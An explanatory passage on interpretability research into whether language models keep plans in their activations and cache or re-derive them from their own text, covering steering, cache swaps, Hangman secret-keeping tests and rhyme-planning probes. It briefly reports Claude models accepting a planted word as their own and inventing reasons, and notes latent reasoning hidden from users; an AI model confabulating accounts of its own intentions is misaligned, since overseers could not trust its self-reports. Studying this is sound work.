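# How language models use the text they have already written as memory for their plans

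## What does a language model carry from one token to the next?

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The software running the model then appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

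Much of what language models write seems to need preparation. For example, they write second lines of verse that rhyme with the first, and they choose "an" rather than "a" before a noun they have not yet written. Researchers want to know whether the model keeps an internal record of where the sentence is heading or works out the direction again at each step from the words already written. The answer matters for monitoring or changing a model's plans, because altering an internal record may achieve little if the model can reconstruct the plan from the text at the next step.

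### Inside one round

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In each run over the text so far, called a forward pass, the network first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Researchers call the running total at one position the residual stream. The vectors that the network computes along the way are called activations. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, one of the models that *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines, has 34 layers, and its residual stream has 2,560 entries at each position.

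Every layer has a part that works on each position separately and a part, attention, that moves information between positions. For attention, the layer multiplies the vector at each position by fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position p with the keys at p and at all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

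attention(p) = Σ α(p, j) · V(j), summed over j ≤ p, where α(p, j) = softmax of Q(p) · K(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The restriction to j ≤ p, called the causal mask, prevents each position from using anything to its right. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while other sampling rules pick one at random according to the probabilities.

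The causal mask keeps the keys and values at earlier positions from changing as the text grows, so programs store them in a key-value cache and compute only the newest position at each step. In the Gemma model, the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token.

### Two steps on one sentence

When a model processes the prompt "The largest land animal is", with each word as one token, the first forward pass has five positions. At "is", attention draws in information from "largest", "land" and "animal", and the final layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next token. Suppose "the" and "an" both have high probabilities and sampling picks "an". The activations at "is" may already contain information about elephants, since "an" fits only if the coming noun phrase starts with a vowel sound.

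The second pass adds a sixth position. The token "an" enters the first layer as its standard vector, which is the same whatever led the model to choose it. Each layer then compares the new position's query with the keys of all six positions and mixes in their values. After the last layer, "elephant" gets most of the probability.

Between the two passes, the program kept the word "an" and the cached keys and values for the first five positions. It used the vector at the top of the stack above "is" to pick "an", then discarded it, so no later position has access to it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess models that reason in vectors instead of words, describes ordinary decoding as discarding whatever the final vector represented beyond the chosen token. This is right about the top of the stack but would be too strong for the layers below. If the output of layer 20 above "is" contains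 information about elephants, attention in layer 21 above "an" can pick it up even if no word has expressed it. Information can move to later positions and to higher layers, but it can return to lower layers only through a written token.

The second pass could produce the same output, "elephant", either by reading information the first pass stored at "is" or by working out the noun again from "largest land animal", using "an" as a further clue.

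### The text as state

The most explicit case for treating the text as the memory comes from Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*. Their subject is the reasoning that many models write before a final answer (the chain of thought), though the mechanism is the same for any output. They treat the model as a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more token. S(0) is the user's input, and each round appends the result:

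S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

The sign ⊕ means "followed by". M is a pure function, which means its output depends only on its input. Random sampling is a slight exception, so Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the input. Once a token has been sampled, it is in the text, so the seed isn't needed to find out that the model chose "an" over "the" in the example. On this view, the sequence S(k) is the state of the computation in the computer science sense, the information that determines what can happen next.

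They illustrate this with an analogy. You are in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board, think, and add one word. You might do a lot of calculation and write down only the result. You might also use a private shorthand, which is one reason readable reasoning can mislead its readers.

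In a shorter, popular version of the paper, Levy and colleagues add an "advanced note" that changes this picture in an important way. To match a real transformer, the forgetful person would have to re-read the board from the beginning in every interval and try to predict each word along the way, which would reconstruct the thinking behind it. The person would then recover the unwritten thoughts that accompanied each word, whereas in the simple version they have only the finished words. A cache makes it unnecessary to repeat the re-reading.

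Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show that state can leave out information a process uses. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a formula gives each number from all those before it. A function that receives the list so far and appends the next number can continue indefinitely with no other memory. They then imagine a function that works out two numbers per call but writes down only the second. It recomputes the missing numbers whenever it needs them, so it can use them even though they are not stored on the list or anywhere else.

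### Why the cache adds nothing, apart from rounding

Levy and colleagues argue that the cache contains only what the model could recompute from the tokens. Their argument proceeds layer by layer. The input vector at position 3 depends on the third token and its place in the sequence. The first layer's output at position 3 depends on the input vectors at positions 1 to 3, and therefore on the first three tokens. The second layer's output there depends on the first layer's outputs at the same three positions, so it also depends on those three tokens, and the same is true of every later layer. Every key and value at position 3 is therefore a function of the first three tokens and the model's fixed weights, and anyone who deletes the cache can rebuild it by running the text through the model.

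In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) tested this on question answering by giving models background facts either as text in the prompt or as a cache computed in advance from the same text. The two methods gave the same output on all 500 questions with Qwen3-8B and all 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell by about six points when the cache came from text without the model's usual chat formatting, as one would expect, since changing the formatting changes the sequence of tokens. Qasim and colleagues had six models of up to 4 billion parameters generate 30 tokens with the cache, and again by reprocessing the entire text at every step. Each model produced the same tokens both ways.

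Real computers round numbers, however, so the order of additions can change the result at 16-bit precision. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache. Every pair of outputs diverged somewhere at 16-bit precision, but the divergences disappeared at 32-bit precision. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 science questions, comparing a cache built token by token with one rebuilt in a single pass from the same tokens. The continuations differed in 166 cases at 16 bits and in none at 32. In the 16-bit runs, the first difference appeared a median of 88 tokens in, so a 30-token comparison could easily have missed it. Lorup also swapped the two caches, and every tested continuation that had diverged then followed the cache it received.

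Strictly speaking, the cache carries information that the tokens do not, because its rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware added numbers. There is little reason to think these errors contain a plan. Lorup found 93 correct answers with one way of building the cache and 95 with the other. Chodavarapu and Xu did get higher accuracy with the cache in eight of nine conditions, so rounding may not be neutral in every setup, but even a systematic rounding bias is very different from a stored plan. Rounding also matters for replay tests, in which researchers run the same fixed tokens through a model with and without an edit to its internals. Unless both runs build their caches in the same way, researchers may mistake a rounding difference for an effect of the edit.

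### What an activation edit breaks

An activation edit is any deliberate change to the activations or the cache during a run. Steering adds a vector to push the output towards a behaviour or topic. Patching replaces activations or cache entries from one run with those from another, to see what effect they have.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the ordinary activation at position i as a function of the earlier activations and the current token, r(i) = F(r(<i), s(i)). Under steering it becomes

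r̃(i) = F(r̃(<i), s̃(i)) + λv

where v is the steering vector, λ sets its strength, and the tilde marks quantities from the steered run. The edit enters directly, through λv, and also through a history of activations that earlier edits have already changed. Nothing in the text records v. The layer-by-layer argument fails at this point, because it assumed that each activation came from the tokens and the weights alone.

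Mishra and colleagues go further and prove that a steered state almost surely matches no possible prompt. Their theorem builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that two different texts almost surely produce different activations and recovered exact prompts from the activations at a single layer. An unedited state therefore identifies one text. But the possible texts are countable, so their activations are only scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost surely moves the state to somewhere between those points. Even if someone designs the vector to match another prompt's state at one position, the states will differ at the next position.

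This result concerns exact equality of vectors. Mishra and colleagues also say that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, which seems to go further than the proof supports, since two slightly different states can easily produce the same words. The narrower result is enough for the question of memory, because it means that someone who has only the text can no longer recompute the state after an edit.

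Edits also differ in what they change. Steering usually changes activations as the network computes them, at one position or at many. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values of past tokens once, after the model has processed the prompt, and makes no further changes during generation. Either kind of edit can leave behind both changed cache entries and tokens that the model would not otherwise have written. Rebuilding the cache from the text erases the changed entries but keeps the tokens.

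### Plans, re-derivation and three separate claims

In this report, a plan is information about later output that affects what the model writes before it gets there. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, which creates a representation of the goal at an earlier position, from backward planning, which uses that representation to produce the words in between. In the elephant sentence, a trace of "elephant" at the position of "is" would be forward planning, and picking "an" because of it would be backward planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea to test for planning. A model counts as planning if steering on internal features linked to a later token removes that token from the output and also changes the words before it. A model that chooses each word only when it reaches it is improvising.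 Planning in this sense doesn't require awareness or deliberation, and a plan can be implicit in activations or explicit in written text.

Re-derivation means that the model works out the intended continuation again from the text so far, instead of reading a stored record of it. This computation still takes place in the model's activations. The claim that a model continues its plan "without internal state" is defensible only if it means that no separate record of the plan persists from step to step. Attention reads keys and values that the network computed at each word's position, not the words themselves, and a researcher can edit these keys and values like any other activations.

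With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that discussions of the subject often run together.

- The text fixes the internal state. This holds for an unedited transformer, up to rounding, and it follows from the architecture.
- A later position can rebuild the intended content from the text. This depends on the model and on the clues. "The largest land animal is an" gives plenty of them, whereas "I am thinking of a number" gives almost none.
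- When the text and an edited state point to different continuations, the text wins. This is a claim about which signal has more influence on the output, and only experiments can settle it.

Even if the text fixes a network's state when nobody edits it, that doesn't tell us which will determine the output when an edit makes them conflict. Two networks could both complete the example with "elephant" in different ways. In one, the position above "an" computes the noun from the representations above "largest", "land" and "animal". In the other, it copies the noun represented above "is". Without edits, the text fixes the state in both. But if we patch a representation of "ostrich" into the position above "is", the first network still writes "elephant", while the second writes "ostrich". Even a network that can rebuild the noun from the text could give more weight to the copy.

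Editing a model's activations sometimes changes what it writes later, even when the text so far stays the same. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open-weight models at a single position near the end of a couplet's first line. The words of that line didn't change, but the second line, several tokens later, tended to end in the rhyme they had steered towards. In most of the models, this happened about as often as an unsteered second line rhymed correctly. The effect depends heavily on where the edit is made. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched activations at the line break between the two lines. Gemma-3-27B followed the patch in up to 63% of samples, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded. Those two models did respond when the patch was made at the rhyme word itself. They appear to retrieve the rhyme information from that word, whereas Gemma has moved it to the line break.

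### Where the picture needs changing

Some models can carry out reasoning steps without writing a token for each one. Coconut, a method that *The Weight of Silence* examines, feeds the final vector at one position back in as the next input instead of selecting a token. In ordinary decoding, only written tokens carry information from the top layer back to the bottom. *Tyler* (2026) likewise inserts vectors among the tokens, where the user cannot see them. The prompt may still determine these vectors, but recovering them requires rerunning the hidden steps, and the visible text no longer shows every input the model received. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) distinguishes such designs from models that loop through their layers several times within one step. Looping gives the model more computation per token but does not by itself put anything new between one token and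 the next.

Recurrent architectures compress all the text they have processed into a fixed-size state, which they update with each token. The text still determines that state unless someone edits it. But a purely recurrent model cannot look up an earlier word, so it can't recover information lost in an update unless someone feeds the text in again.

Many agents, programs in which a model works through a long task with tools, summarise or delete the earlier part of their history to save space. "The text so far" is then only what remains. Memento, a training method from Microsoft, trains the model to do the summarising itself. The model divides its reasoning into blocks and writes a terse summary after each one. The program then deletes the block's cache entries, so the model can no longer access the block, but keeps the summary's entries. The network computed those entries while the full block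 was still visible, so they can contain information that the words of the summary lack. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining words would not restore that information.

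## Can a model keep a plan that it has not written down?

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, draws a blank for each letter, and tells the other player whether each guessed letter is in the word. Chatbots will play the host, but often without having a word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a game from November 2025 against Google's Gemini 3, whose interface showed summaries of the model's private reasoning. In the first turn, the model settled on GALAXY and printed six blanks. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned that the word was JUNGLE and answered no, although GALAXY has two As. Standard chat interfaces discard private reasoning after each turn, so by the second turn the only trace of GALAXY was the number of blanks, which JUNGLE also fits.

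### Forking a game of Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues turned the game into an experiment by writing a program to play the guesser. The program asks the model to choose a word privately, then guesses letters. After four turns, it copies the conversation into several branches. In one branch, it asks the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, it asks a yes-or-no question about whether the word is a particular candidate, and the model may give only a yes or no answer. The five candidates are the revealed word and four others that fit the blanks and letters so far. A model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and hasn't given the word away earlier.

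The table shows the percentage of Hangman games that each model passed. The models are two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, and each setup had 50 games.

| What the model could read besides the dialogue | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

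The private note typically contained the secret word and the letters guessed so far. Both successful setups therefore work by putting the word in text that the model can read and the player can't. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve pieces of the conversation, scored between 0 and 14%. They couldn't retrieve the word because it had never been part of the conversation.

In a second game, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. Models given only the dialogue passed 2 to 26% of these games. Adding the note raised the pass rate to 96% for the larger GPT-OSS model but only to 18% for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B often named the illness during the dialogue, which counts as a failure, so memory problems don't fully explain its low score.

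The point goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), which used the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. They argued that a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. To check this, they proposed waiting until the player gives up and the model names its object, then regenerating that last reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers, which it couldn't do if it had been answering about one object from the start. They noted in a footnote that the model could fix this by recording the object in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible dialogue. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the example into a classroom exercise, compares it to a version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler,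 in which no one picks an object in advance and the questions gradually create one.

### Why an unwritten random choice cannot last

The text determines an unedited transformer's activations, so if the transcripts of two Hangman games are identical, the model can't have chosen PLANET in one and PUZZLE in the other. A random choice lasts only if the sampled tokens reflect it. A model can have an unwritten choice only if the text already determines it, as it would for a model that always picks PLANET when someone proposes Hangman.

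Baldelli and colleagues claim to prove that an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation can't both leave its secret open and answer consistently with it. Suppose the conversation fits both PLANET and PUZZLE, and the player guesses the letter Z. The correct answer depends on which word is the secret, but the agent is equally likely to say yes in either case. This argument assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it excludes a secret that varies from game to game without leaving a trace in the text, but not one that is always the same. An agent that always plays PLANET meets both conditions as the paper defines them, because its answers are consistent and the player can't tell from the conversation which word it has.

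Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this more directly. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His program wrote the "DONE" itself, so every run reached the next question with the same tokens and the same internal state. When he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8. In another version, he let the model sample a choice and kept that choice in the conversation, and later answers favoured it in about 99% of branches.

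These results suggest a different reading of an earlier study. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers and answer yes/no questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had selected. GPT-4o's reply changed in 43% of turns on average, and at least once in every dialogue. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's internal belief was drifting. But Shkolnikov found similar changes in his games when no choice existed, and almost none when the context stated one, so a simpler explanation is that the models held no selection and picked again each time. On this reading, the pick changed because each new question changed the text. Random sampling of the replies can't account for most of the changes, because Luo and colleagues used greedy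 decoding for the model holding the secret wherever they could.

Another way to look for a stored choice is to add up probabilities. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, each in a separate conversation, with 200 trials for each number. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten numbers must add up to one, even if it favours some numbers. Seven models never said yes, so their totals were zero.

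A total of one is much weaker evidence that a model has stored a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, saying yes to 7 in about 60% of trials and to 6 in 20%. But when the range was 1 to 3, its total rose to 2.18, which would be impossible if it were answering from a stored number.

Huang and colleagues also ran a longer game, with up to 250 questions comparing a secret object's size, weight and other properties with those of known objects. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. They attribute the failures mainly to the model not having a secret object in mind. But when they told it the object at every step, it still succeeded in only 21% of games, and in 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons, so this game is weaker evidence about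 memory than the shorter one.

### The chance that two derivations agree

A model with no stored choice can still appear to have one if it tends to reach the same option every time. Suppose it picks option i with probability p(i), and a later step picks again independently with the same probabilities. Both picks land on option i with probability p(i) × p(i), so the chance that they agree is

P(agree) = Σ p(i)²

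The chance that two independent picks agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. If one option has a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.81 to the sum, and the others can add at most 0.01. With twenty equally likely options, the sum is 20 × (1/20)², or 0.05. Agreement also becomes less likely over more steps. The chance that n independent picks all agree is Σ p(i)ⁿ, which falls to about 0.35 after ten picks when one option has a probability of 0.9. If the model writes its first pick down, later steps can read it, and the number of options hardly affects whether they agree.

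In practice, the text changes between picks, so the probabilities may change too. If the first step picks option i with probability p(i) and the later step picks it with probability q(i), the chance that they agree is Σ p(i) q(i). In Hangman, the letters on the board can raise this chance. After "P L _ N E T", almost any English speaker would guess PLANET, and so would a language model. The emitted text works as a partial memory of the word, even though the whole word has never appeared in it.

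A model that strongly favours one word when asked to choose may still answer inconsistently when asked about specific words. In the Hangman study, GPT-OSS 120B had the most concentrated choices of the four models and chose "planet" most often. Yet it passed only 12% of games without private memory, and its most common failure was to answer yes to several candidates. Asking whether the word is "planet" puts that word into the text and has the model judge it, which is a different task from naming a word unprompted.

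### Plans that follow from the prompt

When the prompt determines the answer, a model can settle on its answer well before writing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they compared the probabilities the model would give to a "yes" and a "no" verdict. On average, the model's preference settled on its eventual verdict 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the task. In one task the model was sometimes wrong, and its preference often settled early on the wrong answer too. The model can work out this kind of answer again at any later step, since the numbers are still in the text.

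*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can have a plan before the first token even when a prompt is open-ended and, as in Hangman, many answers would do. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 responses to each of eight prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", from an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to act as an assistant) and from its base version, trained only to predict text. For all eight prompts, the instruction-tuned model's responses were concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's. G. and Lindsey describe this as committing to a single topic before the response begins.

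This is compatible with the Hangman results. If independent samples from the same prompt keep producing the same food, the prompt and the model's weights largely determine the food. The extra training has moved the model away from the case of twenty equal options in the calculation above, towards the case of one strong favourite. Counting topics in finished responses can't show exactly when the model settles on one, so G. and Lindsey also tested what happens when the response starts on the wrong topic.

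For this they used a prefill, which is text that someone other than the model places at the start of its response and that the model then continues. They placed the same opening, such as "Haggis is", after the open prompt about foods and after a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. They then measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. In every domain, the instruction-tuned model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open prompt. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

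G. and Lindsey take the higher entropy as a sign that the prefill conflicted with a cached intention. It could also be a simpler reaction to an unlikely word. They found that the model represents how surprising the latest token was relative to its prediction, and that steering this representation towards higher surprise raises entropy. "Haggis" is a surprising first word after "Think of a food" but an obvious one after "Describe haggis". The model needs only a prediction of the next token to produce that surprise, not a plan for the whole response.

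Models may also settle on an answer after the prompt ends. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models had to answer from one of two contradictory documents. A readout of Qwen's activations identified the chosen document almost perfectly while the model was forming its answer, but readouts at the end of the prompt were much weaker.

### Replacing the cache behind a finished answer

In their most striking experiment, G. and Lindsey edit the cache to test whether Llama-3.1-70B compares its response with something stored at the positions of the user's message. They try to make the model report a prefill that never happened.

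1. The system prompt tells the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response. It must answer the question, analyse its own answer, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".
2. The model answers the open prompt about foods without any prefill, perhaps by writing about pizza. Without an edit, it correctly ends with "not prefilled".
3. The researchers separately run the paired prompt about haggis, which has the same number of tokens, and save the keys and values at the positions of the user's message.
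4. They overwrite the corresponding keys and values in the pizza conversation with the saved ones. The words of that conversation stay the same.
5. The model continues from there, and they check whether its verdict changes.

The edit can start at the first token of the response or much later, when the model begins to analyse its answer with words such as "Now let me". The late start is especially informative because the model has already written about pizza by then, and the cache entries for that text come from the unedited run, so the edit can affect the verdict only through what later positions read from the user's message.

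In each of the eight domains, the model wrongly reported a prefill for at least one starting point. Starting at the first token produced this error in five domains. Trying several starting points gave each domain more than one chance to produce the error, which made eight out of eight easier to reach.

The reverse experiment began with a real prefill about haggis after the open prompt. G. and Lindsey used the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. In these domains, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they replaced the cache at the user's message with entries from the matching specific prompt, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

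They also checked whether the verdict depended on the representation of surprise that affects entropy. At each layer, they split the patch's change to the attention output into a part within the directions that represent surprise and entropy and a part outside them. Adding only the part within those directions did not change the verdict, while adding only the part outside them reproduced the full effect. The explicit verdict therefore seems to use a different mechanism from the rise in entropy.

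It is less clear what the model reads from those positions. G. and Lindsey describe it as stored intent, but the replacement entries come from a message that asks about haggis, so they contain the question as well as any plan for answering it. If the cache indicates that the user asked about haggis and the response is about pizza, the mismatch alone would be a reason to classify the response as a prefill. The reverse patch has the same problem, since it makes a response about haggis fit the apparent question. The model could be reading a stored topic, or it could be working out what a reasonable answer would have been when it gives its verdict.

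The model may store a plan that it could also derive again from the open prompt. While processing the prompt, it could derive "pizza" as its likely topic and leave a trace of that plan in the cache, which later positions then read.

To separate a model's plan from the question it was asked, a researcher has to create a different intention artificially while keeping the question the same. Suppose a model answers the same open prompt twice, writing about pizza in one run and sushi in the other. Swapping the prompt's cache between the runs would change nothing, because the same tokens produce the same cache. The runs diverged only when the program sampled different tokens after the user's message.

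### Planting a word before the prefill

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced their replies with a random word. In the next turn, he asked whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

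Lindsey considered two ways a model could tell whether it had meant to write a word in its response. It could reread the text and work out what it would have said, or it could check the prediction it had already made, which remains available in the activations at earlier positions. To distinguish them, he inserted a random word into the response and added a vector for that word to the activations at the preceding sentence. If the word was "bread", those activations then contained information about bread, though the sentence did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

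He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, counting how often the model called its reply an accident. Adding the vector for the matching word within a certain range of layers lowered that rate, with the largest drop slightly over halfway through the model. He also added vectors for random other words, to control for the effect of making any edit at all. Adding the matching vector only at the later question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", had no similar effect, so the planted word had to come before the reply, as a real intention would. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models.

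This is better evidence for stored intent than the cache swap, because the question stays the same and the edit adds only a trace of one word. It rules out the possibility that the model ignores its earlier activations and goes back to the tokens alone. But the model could still be working out afresh which word the sentence suggests. The vector was added at the positions of the sentence, so a later position doing this would read activations already shifted towards "bread". Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the edit hadn't overwritten it, but a sentence's internal representation can gain a new association and still preserve its words. He describes rereading the input and recalling a finished intention as two ends of a spectrum, with a model able to draw on any representation in between. The experiment also used very few prompt templates,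 and the edit creates a situation that models never meet in training.

The cache swap and the planted word both change how a model judges text that already exists. Whether a stored word shapes the text after it is a separate question. Rhyming verse allows a more direct test of this, because the model has to reach a suitable word several tokens later.

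## Does a model store the word it is heading for, or look back at the text that implies it?

Suppose a model has to complete a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". It might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Three positions matter. The last word of the first line, "fright", sets the rhyme. The line break is the last position the model processes before it starts the second line, so the model could store a plan for that line there. The last word of the second line, "night", shows whether the model completed the rhyme.

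As with "elephant" in the earlier example, the model could read a rhyme stored at the line break or look back at "fright" when it writes the rhyming word. Edits at these two positions can show which it does. An edit at "fright" should change the rhyme in either case, but an edit at the line break should change it only if the model stores something there and uses it later.

### The carrot and the rabbit

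The test goes back to a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke its activations into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

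The researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green", testing one position at a time. Only the edit at the line break changed the ending. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) considers this the study's clearest evidence for planning. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The edits also changed the words leading up to the ending. For example, with "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

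The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar and colleagues add that the study did not analyse activations at the last word of the first line, so it's unclear how much Haiku also reads from there. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so later studies have used open models.

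### A rhyme that most models store but do not use

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They began with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activation vector h at one position and layer and estimates which word will end the second line:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training a probe adjusts W and b but does not change the language model. Ma and Rui trained each probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 more. The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the probes at the line break did far better than such guesses in the largest model of each family.

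Probes at the line break also did better than probes at later positions. In Gemma-3, the gap between the line break and the first token of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The newest token's activations are therefore a poor place to look for the rhyme. It is easiest to read at the end of the first line, and later positions can fetch it from there through attention.

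Ma and Rui's patching experiment tested whether the models use this information. The patches came from a prompt with a different last word, such as "fear" in place of "fright", so a successful patch should make the second line rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear." The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the new word when they patched all layers at one position. Each number is based on 100 samples.

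| Model | Patch at the rhyme word (%) | Patch at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Both patches work in Gemma-3-27B because information about the rhyme passes through both positions. Patching one layer at a time shows at what depth it moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Patches at the rhyme word work well in the early layers, but their effect drops sharply around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, patches at the line break start to work, and their effect peaks at layer 33. By then the line break has its own copy of the rhyme, and the rest of the line depends mainly on that copy. This shift doesn't happen in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where patches at the rhyme word remain effective across the layers.

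Steering led to the same conclusion. Ma and Rui took the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds and added it at a single position. When they added it at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, between layers 30 and 40, the model produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines. Adding it at the line break had almost no effect in the other two models.

They then looked for the attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyme word. The top head, in layer 30, put about 99% of its attention on that word. Replacing the outputs of the top three heads together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples.

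Ma and Rui used a stricter test to isolate the route through these heads. They changed only the rhyme word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unedited run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of samples, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the line break's entire activation vector at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just before the handover.

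These patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer the success rate varied from 40 to 90% between pairs, so the share that the five heads account for is uncertain. But the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this variation to explain. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, too, a probe can read information about the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that this information may be a by-product, because the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word whether or not anything later uses the result.

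### How planning can be universal while stored plans are rare

Maar and colleagues' results match Ma and Rui's on where edits work, although their description of implicit planning as "a universal mechanism" seems to conflict with Ma and Rui's conclusion. They base that description on the steering experiments described earlier, in which they chose the best position for each model. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma2 9B also suggests that size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break, because Ma and Rui found no such effect in the larger Gemma-3-12B.

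Steering at the rhyme word is weak evidence for a stored plan. If an edit makes "fright" look like a word that rhymes with "fear", the model will get the wrong sound whenever it looks back at that word. This would happen even in a model that didn't compute the rhyme until the last word of the rhyming line.

Maar and colleagues found better evidence in the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect, they took second lines a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the ending. All 23 models recovered the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Models recovered the new rhyme sound at similar rates from lines written under steering.

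The coming rhyme influences the words before it, which is enough to count as a plan. The model can look back at the earlier word that fixes the rhyme whenever it needs to, without storing a separate copy at the line break. All models may plan in this sense, even if few store the rhyme anywhere other than at that earlier word.

Even a model with a stored copy may not depend on it. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed well when they blocked only one, but poorly when they blocked both. So if an edit removed the copy at the line break, the model could still recover the rhyme from the rhyme word already in the text.

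### What happens when a model looks back

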